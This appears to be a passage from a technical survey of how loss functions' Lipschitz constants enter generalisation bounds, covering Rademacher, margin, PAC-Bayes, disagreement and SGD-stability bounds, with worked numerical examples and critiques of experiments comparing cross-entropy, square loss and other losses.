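The second row applies to guarantees about the error rate. In that row, the hinge's term alone exceeds 1, so its bound is vacuous. The bound for cross-entropy is not much better, because the training loss and the confidence term are added to the 0.82. With score vectors of length at most 10, the largest cross-entropy is about 14, and at 95% confidence the confidence term of the standard bound is 0.26 before rescaling. A version of the bound that uses the average complexity over samples reduces this term to 0.08. Dividing 0.08 by $\ln 2$ and adding the result to 0.82 gives 0.93, so a classifier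 with an average training loss of 0.05 or more would have no guarantee.

### How the bound depends on the number of classes

The constant for cross-entropy is the same for any number of classes, but the bound above still grows with $\sqrt K$. Older bounds grew faster. They started from an inequality by Koltchinskii and Panchenko, which Lei and colleagues quote:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_h\sum_i\epsilon_i\max_j h_j(x_i) \le \sum_{j=1}^K\mathbb{E}\sup_h\sum_i\epsilon_i h_j(x_i).$$

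This removes the maximum in a margin loss but introduces a sum of $K$ complexities. The early bounds also summed over the possible true classes, which made them quadratic in $K$. Kuznetsov and co-workers later reduced the dependence to linear.

The inequality is loose because its right-hand side maximises over each class's weights separately. In the example, the weights of all ten classes together have length at most $R$, but the right-hand side allows each class's weights to have length $R$, so the whole matrix could have length $\sqrt{10}R$. Lei and colleagues kept the shared limit by replacing the random signs with Gaussian random numbers, to which a comparison inequality called Slepian's lemma applies. This reduced the dependence on the number of classes to $\sqrt K$ for the Crammer-Singer hinge, and Maurer's lemma gives the same rate.

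To get from $\sqrt K$ to a logarithm, they switched to the maximum norm. Both the Crammer-Singer hinge and cross-entropy have constant 2 in that norm for any $K$, so to know every loss to within $2\varepsilon$ it is enough to know every score to within $\varepsilon$. There are $nK$ scores in the training data. Each is a linear function of the same long weight vector, evaluated at an input that contains $x_i$ in the block for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The number of weight vectors needed to approximate all these scores has a logarithm of about $(RM/\varepsilon)^2$ times the logarithm of $nK$. The number of classes therefore enters only through a logarithm. In the resulting bound,

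$$\frac{54\,RM}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\log_2^{3/2}\!\big(\sqrt2\,n^{3/2}K\big)\right),$$

the $\sqrt K$ is gone, for multinomial logistic regression (a linear model with cross-entropy) as well as for the Crammer-Singer hinge.

The logarithmic bound grows more slowly with the number of classes than the square-root bound in the same paper, but it starts much higher. In the example, the logarithmic bound is 346 and the square-root bound is 1.42. With 1,000 classes, they are 479 and 14.2. The logarithmic bound is smaller only above about 2.7 million classes, which is more than 50 for every training example, and by then both bounds exceed 700. More data doesn't help, because $n$ also appears inside the logarithm. The result is best read as evidence that the $\sqrt K$ in the other bound comes from the proof, not from the learning problem.

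The limit on the weights also affects the dependence on $K$. Lei and colleagues consider norms that combine the lengths of the $K$ classes' weight vectors with an $\ell_p$ norm. For $p \le 2$, the maximum-norm bound grows only logarithmically in $K$. For larger $p$, it grows like $K^{1/2-1/p}$, up to logarithmic factors, and reaches $\sqrt K$ at $p = \infty$, where each class has its own limit.

Foster and Rakhlin proved a maximum-norm contraction lemma in 2019 that does not require linear scores. It bounds the complexity of the losses by the product of the maximum-norm constant, $\sqrt K$, the largest worst-case complexity of any single class's score, and a logarithmic factor in the sample size. With a separate limit $R$ for each class, this gives about $\sqrt K\,RM/\sqrt n$, which agrees with the result for large $p$. Maurer's lemma gives $K\,RM/\sqrt n$ in that case, which is 32 times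 as large for 1,000 classes if we ignore constants and logarithms. If the classes share one limit, the whole limit could still go to a single class, so Foster and Rakhlin's lemma again gives $\sqrt K$ and has no advantage over Maurer's.

### Two constants for one loss

Almost all of the Weston-Watkins hinge's Euclidean constant comes from the true class's score, but a single constant treats all directions as if they were equally steep. Lei and colleagues therefore use a condition with two constants:

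$$|\ell(z)-\ell(z')| \le L_1\,\|z-z'\|_2 + L_2\,|z_y-z'_y| .$$

The Weston-Watkins hinge for $K$ classes satisfies the two-constant Lipschitz condition with $L_1 = \sqrt K$ and $L_2 = K$. The corresponding contraction lemma gives a bound with two terms. In the first, $L_1$ multiplies the complexity of the whole score vector, which uses $K$ random numbers per example and grows like $\sqrt K$. In the second, $L_2$ multiplies the complexity of the true class's score alone, which uses one random number per example and does not grow with $K$. Both terms are therefore proportional to $K$. With the single constant $K+\sqrt K$, the bound would grow like $K^{3/2}$.

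As with the logarithmic bound, the better rate doesn't help when there are few classes. For ten classes, the two-constant bound is 4.48, slightly above the 3.79 from Maurer's lemma with the exact constant. The two-constant bound is smaller from 14 classes on, and for 1,000 classes it is about nine times smaller, at 448 against 3,998.

For the top-$k$ hinge, the pair is $(1/\sqrt k, 1)$, and the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{K/k}+1$. In the example, the bound falls from 0.93 at $k=1$ to 0.54 at $k=5$, and it doesn't depend on $K$ if $k$ is a fixed share of the classes. The single constant $1+1/\sqrt k$ doesn't reflect this improvement, because it never falls below 1. $L_1$ can even be zero, as in a loss by Jenssen and co-workers that uses only the true class's score and requires the scores to sum to zero. The bound for that loss is independent of the number of classes.

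### Margin bounds for deep networks

Bounds on the error rate usually use the ramp loss from the section on perturbed inputs, whose average is at most the share of examples with margin below $\gamma$. Its slope is $1/\gamma$, so the contraction lemma divides the complexity of the scores by $\gamma$. In the ten-class example, this gives

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \text{share of training margins below } \gamma \;+\; \frac{0.57}{\gamma} \;+\; \text{confidence term}.$$

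A margin of 5.7 on nearly all training examples would reduce the middle term to 0.1. As with the certified radius, the loss used in training affects the bound only through the margins and weights it produces.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky extended this to deep networks in 2017. Let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of the $i$th layer's weight matrix. For each unit in the layer, take the distance of its weight vector from a reference value chosen before seeing the data, and let $b_i$ be the sum of these distances. With ReLU activations and inputs of root-mean-square length $X$, the complexity term is of the order of

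$$\frac{X}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_i s_i\;\left(\sum_i (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The product of the $s_i$ is the usual upper bound on the network constant, so the term depends on this constant divided by the margin. The same ratio determines the certified radius, so a network with large certified radii on its training data also has a small value of this factor.

The other factor measures the number and size of the layers, and it is large even in a 1-Lipschitz network. For ten orthogonal layers with 256 units each and zero as the reference, every $s_i$ is 1 and every $b_i$ is 256, so this factor is $10^{3/2}\times256 \approx 8{,}100$. With inputs of length 10, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples, the term is about 360. References close to the trained weights would reduce it, but the term would have to shrink several hundredfold before the bound became informative.

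For ordinary networks, the product of the norms adds a further large overestimate. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) evaluated a later norm-based bound by Galanti and co-workers on trained networks. The bound on the error was $3\times10^8$ percent for a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50%, and $4\times10^{21}$ percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%. They attribute this to cross-entropy, which keeps increasing the weight norms during training. They also cite an earlier comparison in which norm-based measures sometimes ranked networks in the wrong order, so such bounds can be unreliable even for comparing networks.

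### Learning with 1-Lipschitz classifiers

If the architecture guarantees a network constant of 1, we can bound the generalisation gap for all 1-Lipschitz functions at once, without counting layers or weights. Béthune and colleagues prove that the training loss of 1-Lipschitz networks converges to the test loss as the training set grows. They also prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a margin are PAC-learnable, which means that a finite number of examples is enough to reach any desired accuracy with high probability. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, so in principle the network can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting.

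Constraining the Lipschitz constant does not guarantee generalisation without a margin. The 1-Lipschitz network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-100 almost perfectly cannot have done better than chance on new images. According to Béthune and colleagues, ordinary training is roughly equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network at a temperature close to zero. Tiny margins are then enough to make the loss small, and the network can reach 100% training accuracy without any guarantee for new data.

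A packing argument shows why a margin makes learning possible, and why learning may still take an enormous number of examples. If a 1-Lipschitz score is at least $m$ on one class and at most $-m$ on the other, two points with different labels must be at least $2m$ apart. Conversely, if all points in a set are at least $2m$ apart, every possible labelling of them can be fitted by some 1-Lipschitz score. The size of the largest such set therefore determines how much a classifier could memorise, and the number of examples needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to it.

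In a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, this set has at least $(1/(2m))^d$ points and at most $(1+1/m)^d$. It is finite and doesn't depend on the architecture, but for $m = 0.1$ and the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, it has at least $5^{784}$ points, or about $10^{548}$. Bounds on the average loss have the same problem. Over all 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set, the gap shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is 3 or more, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data.

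Real images occupy a small part of the pixel space, and if they lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension replaces $d$. With ten dimensions and $m = 0.1$, the packing still has at least 9.8 million points, far more than CIFAR-10 has images. The linear example avoided this problem because linear functions are a tiny subset of all Lipschitz functions. A practical network also implements only some 1-Lipschitz functions, but a guarantee that uses this must again depend on the architecture.

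### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the complexity of a class with the distance between two distributions over weights. The prior $P$ must be fixed before seeing the data, while the posterior $Q$ may depend on the data. The bound applies to a classifier with weights drawn at random from $Q$, and its main term grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(Q\|P)$. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, with $Q$ centred on the trained weights $w$ and $P$ on zero, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as the noise $\sigma$ increases.

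In practice, people use the trained weights without noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the cost of removing the noise. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ and smoothness constant $\beta$, and weights of length at most $R$, the main part of this cost is proportional to

$$\frac{R\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\beta^2 J + L^2 H} .$$

$J$ depends on the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and $H$ on the second derivatives. The curvature of the loss matters wherever the scores change with the weights, and its slope matters where that change is nonlinear. For linear scores $H = 0$, so the loss constant drops out of this term.

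For unbounded losses such as cross-entropy, the loss constant also multiplies the divergence term, together with the square root of the number of weights. If the inputs in the ten-class example have 784 dimensions and length at most 1, the terms added to the training loss come to about 20 even with the best $\sigma$, compared with 0.57 for the complexity term from Maurer's lemma. For bounded losses, the range of the loss replaces the constant in that term, and the number of weights disappears. With the summed sigmoid loss, rescaled to be at least 1 on every error, the added terms in the same example come to about 2.1.

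Lemire Paquin and colleagues report that their bounded version is tighter than the Rademacher bound for moderate weight norms. The Rademacher bound adds 2.8 in this example, which agrees with their finding, but about a third of that is its confidence term. With the sharper confidence term used above, it adds only 2.0, slightly less than the PAC-Bayes value. The details of the proofs therefore matter more here than the choice of approach, and neither bound is informative.

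The results are worse for neural networks. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and found that both their bound and an earlier margin-based one equal 1 at the true sample size, even with the free parameters optimised. To compare the two bounds, they had to assume between $6\times10^9$ and $10^{11}$ examples. They also replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values seen during training, which makes the results optimistic. With these changes, their bound grew as the hidden layer's width to the power of 0.27 to 0.38, and the margin-based bound as the width to the power of 0.46 to 0.76. The test error fell slightly as the width increased, so both bounds predicted the wrong trend.

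A vacuous bound can still suggest what to penalise in training. In the same paper, a penalty based on $\sqrt{\beta^2J^2+L^2H}$, with $J$ and $H$ estimated at the current weights, raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7% at a batch size of 4,096. Only versions that accounted for batch normalisation or rescaled each layer's weights gave a meaningful improvement. This supports the two derivatives as useful measures of overfitting but doesn't test the bound, because the proof requires the worst case over all weights, which the penalty ignores.

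### Disagreement bounds

Bazinet and colleagues avoid measuring the complexity of the network altogether. They train a second, simpler model that has a good generalisation bound of its own, and then check on unlabelled data how closely the two models agree. Let $d$ be the average $\ell_1$ distance between their softmax probabilities on $m$ unlabelled inputs, and let $C$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of these probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

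$$\text{loss of the network} \;\le\; \text{loss of the simple model} + 2C\,\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\frac d2, \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where both losses are expected losses on new data. The function $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$ gives an upper confidence limit for the true average disagreement. The constant now multiplies the distance between two particular models, so the network can have any size and architecture.

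This bound fails for cross-entropy, because the slope of the loss in the probabilities is unbounded. Mixing a small constant into the softmax output, or clamping the output, makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but Bazinet and colleagues report that it is typically so large that the bounds are vacuous. They mix in a uniform distribution with weight 0.001, so with ten classes the smallest possible probability is 0.0001. The loss is then at most 9.21, but its slope can reach about 10,000. Even if the two models agreed perfectly on all 9,000 CIFAR-10 images used to measure disagreement, the second term at 99% confidence would be about 10, more than the largest possible loss.

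The loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the scores is only $\sqrt2$, but the confidence limit requires an upper limit on the distance between two score vectors, and in general there is none. If both models' score vectors had length at most 10, the same argument applied to the scores would add only about 0.014 when the models agree perfectly. A limit on the scores is therefore much more useful here than a limit on the probabilities.

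The method works for losses with a moderate constant. Bazinet and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify Amazon reviews, and bounded their Huber loss, a smooth loss that cannot exceed 0.18 in this setting. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, not far below the maximum, although the test loss was only 0.010.

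Their other versions don't use a Lipschitz constant. One counts how often the two models predict different classes, and it gave error bounds of 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10 for the same networks for which the norm-based bound failed completely. The simple model behind these results was a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so the guarantee is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. If the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images had labels and the network misclassified 5.84% of them, a standard confidence limit would directly give an error bound of about 6.5%. Disagreement bounds are most useful when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce.

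### Smoothness and the square root of the loss

Using a Lipschitz constant means treating every example as if it were on the steepest part of the loss. This is pessimistic for a classifier that fits the training data well, since most of its losses are close to zero, where smooth losses are nearly flat. If a non-negative function $\varphi$ has smoothness constant $\beta$, its slope satisfies $\varphi'^2 \le 2\beta\varphi$, because otherwise a step downhill would make $\varphi$ negative. The slope of $\sqrt\varphi$ is $\varphi'/(2\sqrt\varphi)$, which is therefore at most $\sqrt{\beta/2}$. So every smooth non-negative loss has a Lipschitz square root.

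*Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) bases its generalisation bounds on this weaker property, assuming Gaussian data and a loss that depends on a single score. The table compares the three kinds of constant for common binary losses as functions of the margin.

| Loss | Lipschitz constant | Smoothness constant | Lipschitz constant of the square root |
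|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1/4 | 0.32 |
| Hinge | 1 | none | none |
| Squared hinge | none | 2 | 1 |
| Squared loss $(1-m)^2$ | none | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential | none | none | none |

The square roots of the squared losses have a Lipschitz constant of 1, although the contraction lemma can't handle these losses without a limit on the scores. The square root of the hinge loss has no finite constant, because $\sqrt{1-m}$ becomes infinitely steep as the margin $m$ approaches 1. Some losses that aren't smooth still have a Lipschitz square root. For example, $(|z|-y)^2$, which is used in phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements whose signs are missing), has a kink at $z = 0$, but its square root $\big||z|-y\big|$ has constant 1. Zhou and colleagues name phase retrieval and regression with a ReLU output as the main non-smooth cases that their results add to earlier results based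 on smoothness.

The bounds take a different form, known as an optimistic rate. If $\kappa$ is the Lipschitz constant of the square root and $r$ is the complexity of the scores, then up to constant factors

$$\sqrt{\text{expected loss}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{training loss}} + \kappa\, r .$$

The optimistic bound on the gap depends on the training loss. For the logistic loss with a single linear score, $RM = 10$ and 50,000 examples, $r$ is 0.045 and the Lipschitz bound on the gap is 0.089 whatever the training loss. Ignoring constant factors, the optimistic bound is about 0.015 at a training loss of 0.25, and only 0.0002 when the training loss is close to zero. When the training loss is zero, the optimistic bound depends on the squared complexity instead of the complexity, so it shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

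This result explains how a model that fits its training data perfectly can still have a useful guarantee if the complexity of its scores is small. Zhou and colleagues use it to rederive known results about such models. However, assuming Gaussian data is a serious restriction for image classifiers, and the complexity $r$ of a deep network is as hard to bound as before.

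## How does the constant enter generalisation bounds based on stable training?

A training method generalises well if no single training example has much influence on the resulting model. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard bound on this influence is proportional to the square of the loss's Lipschitz constant in the network's weights. Some researchers therefore recommend losses with low constants. The experimental support for this advice is weak, and the square loss, which has no global Lipschitz constant, often does as well as cross-entropy.

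### Uniform stability

A training method is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if replacing any one of its $n$ training examples changes the trained model's loss on any input and label by at most $\varepsilon$. If the method is random, for instance because it shuffles the data, the definition uses the average loss over that randomness. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) adapted this definition from earlier work by Bousquet and Elisseeff.

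A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is unstable. Replacing one training example can turn a correct prediction at that example's original location into a wrong one, so $\varepsilon = 1$ for the zero-one loss.

To see why stability limits the generalisation gap, suppose we replace the training example $z_i$ with a fresh one and train again. The new model was not trained on $z_i$, so its expected loss on $z_i$ is the expected loss on new data. The original model was trained on $z_i$, so its loss there, averaged over $i$, is the training loss. The expected gap is therefore the average rise in loss on a training example when we replace it. Sutherland (2023), in *Stability, Regularization, and Convex Problems*, points out that this is an equality. Uniform stability limits the rise to $\varepsilon$ for every example, so the expected gap is at most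 $\varepsilon$.

This result concerns the average over training sets. For a loss with range $B$, Sutherland also derives a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \varepsilon + (2n\varepsilon + B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Because $n$ multiplies $\varepsilon$, this bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks about as fast as $1/n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50,000 examples, the second term exceeds 5 at 95% confidence. According to Sutherland, a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ is enough in newer proofs, at least for deterministic methods.

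### Two runs that differ in one example

At each step, SGD picks a training example $z$ and moves the weights $w$ against the gradient of its loss, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\nabla\ell(w_t; z)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the weights. Hardt and colleagues compare two runs with the same starting weights and the same random choices on two training sets that differ in one example. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two weight vectors after $t$ steps, so $d_0 = 0$.

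With probability $1-1/n$, SGD picks an example that both sets contain. Both runs then apply the same update rule. If the loss is convex with smoothness constant $\beta$ and the step size $\alpha$ is at most $2/\beta$, this update cannot move the runs further apart. If the model has a single weight, the update multiplies the difference between the runs by $1-\alpha c$, where $c$ is the average second derivative between the two points. Since $c$ lies between 0 and $\beta$, the factor lies between −1 and 1.

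With probability $1/n$, SGD picks the example that differs. Each run moves by at most $\alpha_tL$, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. Combining the two cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{t+1} \le \mathbb{E}\,d_t + \frac{2\alpha_tL}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,d_T \le \frac{2L}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t$$

after $T$ steps. A distance of $d_T$ between the weights changes the loss by at most $L\,d_T$, and therefore

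$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t .$$

The constant is squared because it limits both how far one example can move the weights and how much that movement can change the loss.

With a fixed step size $\alpha$ and $E$ passes through the data, $T = En$ and the bound becomes $2L^2\alpha E$. The number of examples cancels, so more data lowers the bound only if the step size also falls. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy and inputs of length at most 1, $L^2 = 2$. Ten passes then give a bound of 0.04 with a step size of 0.001, and a bound of 4 with a step size of 0.1, which is more than the initial loss of 2.3 for an untrained ten-class classifier.

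A penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights removes the dependence on training time. For the weights that minimise the penalised training loss, Sutherland proves that $\varepsilon \le 4L^2/(\mu n)$. A larger $\mu$ makes training more stable but fits the data less well. Compared with the best classifier whose weights have length at most $B_w$, the penalty adds at most $\mu B_w^2/2$ to the loss. The sum of this term and the bound on $\varepsilon$ is smallest at $\mu = (L/B_w)\sqrt{8/n}$, where it equals $LB_w\sqrt{8/n}$.

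In the previous section's example, with 50,000 examples and weights of length up to 10, this choice of $\mu$ bounds the expected gap for cross-entropy by 0.089, compared with 0.57 for the Rademacher complexity term. The stability bound also doesn't grow with the number of classes, because cross-entropy's Euclidean constant doesn't. This is further evidence that the $\sqrt K$ in the Rademacher bound came from the proof. However, the Rademacher bound holds with high probability for every classifier in the class, and the simple high-probability version of the stability bound would add about 49 to the bound.

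### Losses that are not smooth or not convex

The Crammer-Singer hinge has the same Lipschitz constant as cross-entropy but isn't smooth, so an update on a shared example can move the two runs further apart. For example, if the loss is $\max(0, 1-w)$ for a single weight and the runs are at 0.99 and 1.01, a step of size 0.1 moves the first to 1.09 and leaves the second where it is, which increases their distance from 0.02 to 0.08.

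For any convex loss, such a step adds at most $4\alpha^2L^2$ to the squared distance. Over $T$ steps, shared examples alone could separate the runs by $2\alpha L\sqrt T$ and change the loss by $2\alpha L^2\sqrt T$. With ten passes and a step size of 0.001, the change in loss could reach 2.8, against a bound of 0.04 for cross-entropy. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* proves upper and lower bounds for this case. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers the common variant in which each step also includes a share of earlier steps.

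Without convexity, the second derivative can be negative, and a shared update can multiply the distance by up to $1+\alpha\beta$. If $\alpha\beta = 0.1$, a thousand steps could multiply it by $10^{41}$. Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by assuming that the step size falls at least as fast as $c/t$. The two runs are identical until SGD first picks the example that differs, and the probability that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. If it happens later, the steps are already small. For a loss between 0 and 1, choosing the best $t_0$ and writing $r$ for $\beta c$ gives

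$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{r+1}{r\,(n-1)}\,\left(2cL^2\,T^{r}\right)^{1/(r+1)} .$$

The Lipschitz constant matters less here than in the convex bound, which is proportional to $L^2$. At $r = 1$, the bound is proportional to $L$. At $r = 9$, it is proportional to $L^{0.2}$, so reducing $L$ by a factor of 4 lowers the bound by only 24%.

The bound can be small, but only with unusually small step sizes. With $L^2 = 2$, $\beta = 1/2$, $c = 2$ and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.08, but the step size is at most 0.00004 by the end of the first pass.

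### From the loss constant to the constant in the weights

The $L$ in these bounds limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, while the loss constant $\lambda$ limits how fast it can change with the scores. By the chain rule, $L \le \lambda G$, where $G$ is the largest change in the scores that a unit change in the weights can cause. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy, $L = \lambda G$, because the gradient with respect to the weights is the matrix $(p-e_y)x^\top$. If the inputs have length at most $R$, then $L = \sqrt2R$ and the convex bound becomes $4R^2\sum_t\alpha_t/n$.

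In a deeper network, $G$ depends on the weights, so it is unbounded unless the weights are bounded. For example, if a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the score $vux$, the score changes at rate $ux$ with $v$ and at rate $vx$ with $u$. At $u = v = 10$ and $x = 1$, the sensitivity is 14.1, and $L^2$ is 200 times $\lambda^2$. If both weights grow to 40, $L^2$ increases another 16-fold, which would cancel the benefit of switching from cross-entropy to a loss whose Lipschitz constant is a quarter as large.

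Many training programs clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a chosen length. Hardt and colleagues note that clipping directly limits the $L$ in their bounds. It limits how far one example can move the weights, but it doesn't change the loss we use to evaluate the model, so the second factor of $L$ remains.

### Why a lower constant need not help

The mean absolute error on probabilities has a quarter of cross-entropy's loss constant. At the same step size, the convex bound on its generalisation gap is therefore 16 times smaller. Part of this reduction comes from taking smaller effective steps, since multiplying a loss by 4 and dividing the step size by 4 leaves every SGD update unchanged. If we quadruple the step size for the mean absolute error, so that its largest steps are as long as cross-entropy's, the factor falls to 4. If we also scale both losses to be at least 1 on every error,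 it falls to 2.9.

Changing the temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 2, cross-entropy has half the Lipschitz constant, but a linear classifier needs weights with twice the norm to reach the same losses, so the bound $LB_w\sqrt{8/n}$ for penalised training stays the same.

The mean absolute error also isn't convex, even for a linear classifier, so the convex bound doesn't apply to it. The constant has a smaller effect in the non-convex bound.

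More importantly, the expected loss on new data is the training loss plus the gap, so a small gap does not guarantee a small test error. Sutherland gives the example of a method that ignores the data and always returns the zero function, so it is perfectly stable but learns nothing. With many classes, training with the mean absolute error can come close to learning nothing, because the loss has weak gradients early in training. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 17%, and no reduction of the gap could make up for that.

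### Experiments that chose a loss by its constant

Akbari, Awais and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Loss Function Affect Generalization Performance of Deep Learning*, turned the stability argument into advice: "choose a stable loss function, generalize better". They derived a generalisation bound for SGD that grows with the loss's maximum value and the square of its Lipschitz constant. They tested the advice on estimating a person's age from a photograph.

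The bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the network's output, where Hardt and colleagues use the constant in the weights, so the sensitivity $G$ is missing. *Lipschitzness effect of a loss function on generalization performance* (Lashkari and Gheibi, 2024) extends the result to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the size of its past gradients. One of the paper's lemmas states that Adam's running average of the gradients is never longer than the constant in the output. A linear score with the hinge loss and an input of length 10 is a counterexample. The constant in the output is 1, but the gradient in the weights has length 10, and the average equals this gradient at the first step.

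For age estimation, each age is a class, and the target is a bell-shaped distribution around the true age, because neighbouring ages look alike. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Akbari and colleagues proposed the generalised Jeffries-Matusita distance,

$$\sum_k \left|\,t_k^{a} - p_k^{a}\,\right|^{1/a},$$

where $t$ is the target distribution, $p$ the prediction and $a$ a parameter, usually 1/2. They report significant improvements. A longer version, *A Theoretical Insight into the Effect of Loss Function*, adds head pose estimation and ratings of how attractive an image is, and again reports better generalisation than with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

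These experiments don't isolate the Lipschitz constant. The new loss differs from the old one in shape, scale and largest value, and it has a parameter $a$ to tune, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence lacks. Akbari and colleagues found the best performance with $a$ between 0.3 and 0.6. The theory doesn't clearly separate the two losses either. Lashkari and Gheibi acknowledge that the Kullback-Leibler divergence has no finite Lipschitz constant in the probabilities unless values near zero are excluded, and state that the new loss avoids this problem. But at $a = 1/2$ the new loss's slope in $p_k$ is $1-\sqrt{t_k/p_k}$, which is also unbounded as $p_k$ approaches zero.

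*Reduced Jeffries-Matusita distance* (Lashkari and Gheibi, 2024) uses the same approach to obtain a loss for ordinary classification, $1-\sqrt{p_y}$, which is half of generalised cross-entropy with $q = 1/2$. Its loss constant is therefore 0.27, and $\lambda^2$ is 27 times smaller than for cross-entropy. The inequality in the theorem comparing the two constants is printed the wrong way round, but the proof is for the intended direction.

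Lashkari and Gheibi tested the loss on photographs of landscapes and buildings from the Intel data set and on CiteSeer, a network of articles linked by citations. Both data sets have six classes.

| Data set | Model | Optimiser | Cross-entropy | $1-\sqrt{p_y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | ResNet-50 | Adam | 93.03% | 93.33% |
| Intel | ResNet-50 | AdamW | 92.40% | 93.27% |
| Intel | VGG16 | SGD | 79.55% | 79.65% |
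| CiteSeer | GCN | Adam | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| CiteSeer | GraphSAGE | Adam | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CiteSeer | GAT | Adam | 62.1% | 62.4% |

All six test accuracies are higher with the new loss, but the differences are tiny and have no error bars. The Intel test set has 3,000 images, so the gain of 0.3 points with Adam is nine images. On CiteSeer, with 1,000 test articles, the gains are three to six articles. The image networks were pre-trained, and only their new final layers learned from the Intel data, so the results give little evidence about training a whole network.

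The experiments used the same settings for both losses, so they isolate the effect of the choice of loss but not of its constant. With Adam, the scale of the loss has almost no effect on training. Doubling the loss produces nearly the same model and doubles the generalisation gap, but it quadruples the main term of Lashkari and Gheibi's bound for Adam, which contains the squared constant. Any real benefit in the Adam runs must therefore come mostly from the loss's shape.

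The paper's plots also show a much smaller gap with the new loss, but each gap is measured in the units of its own loss. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on training examples and 0.90 on validation examples. The gap for this same model is 0.095 in cross-entropy and 0.046 in the new loss.

### Square loss against cross-entropy

A low Lipschitz constant does not seem essential to good performance, because the square loss has no finite one and often does as well as cross-entropy. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, with five random initialisations each. The square loss did at least as well on 22 of them, including several ties. The table gives error rates for some of the tasks.

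| Task | Classes | Model | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | BERT | 16.2% | 17.9% |
| Predicting text (enwik8) | 204 | Transformer-XL | 23.3% | 22.5% |
| Speech recognition (Librispeech, words) | 1,000 | VGG and BLSTM | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | EfficientNet | 25.4% | 23.0% |

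The square loss did better than cross-entropy on language and speech, and slightly worse on vision. Hui and Belkin caution against concluding much from this pattern, since EfficientNet is the only vision model for which the two losses gave very different results. They took the architectures and most settings from work that had tuned them for cross-entropy, so the comparison probably favours cross-entropy somewhat.

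Similarly, Ryan Rifkin's 2002 thesis, cited by Hui and Belkin, found the square loss essentially equivalent to the hinge loss for kernel classifiers, although the hinge loss has a finite Lipschitz constant.

Hui and Belkin's experiments don't isolate the constant either. They raised the learning rate for the square loss and removed the softmax layer, which appeared to impede training. For most tasks with 42 or more classes, they also rescaled the loss to

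$$\frac1K\left(k\,(z_y-M)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}z_j^2\right),$$

with $k = 15$ and $M = 30$ for 1,000 classes. The reason is similar to the problem with the mean absolute error. When all scores are zero, the unscaled loss ($k = M = 1$) has a gradient of length only 0.002 for 1,000 classes. Rescaling raises this to 0.9, close to the value for cross-entropy. It makes the loss much steeper, which by the stability argument should increase the gap, yet Hui and Belkin found that it speeds up training and improves performance when there are very many classes. They did not rescale the loss for enwik8, despite its 204 classes, and cross-entropy won there.

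On Librispeech, the square loss also needed more passes through the data than cross-entropy to reach its best result. Stopping it after the same number of passes raised its word error rate from 9.8% to 10.3%. Longer training makes the SGD stability bound larger, but here it lowered the test error. The square loss's accuracy varied less between random initialisations on 21 of the 28 tasks, but the stability in the bound concerns changes to the training set, which stayed the same here.

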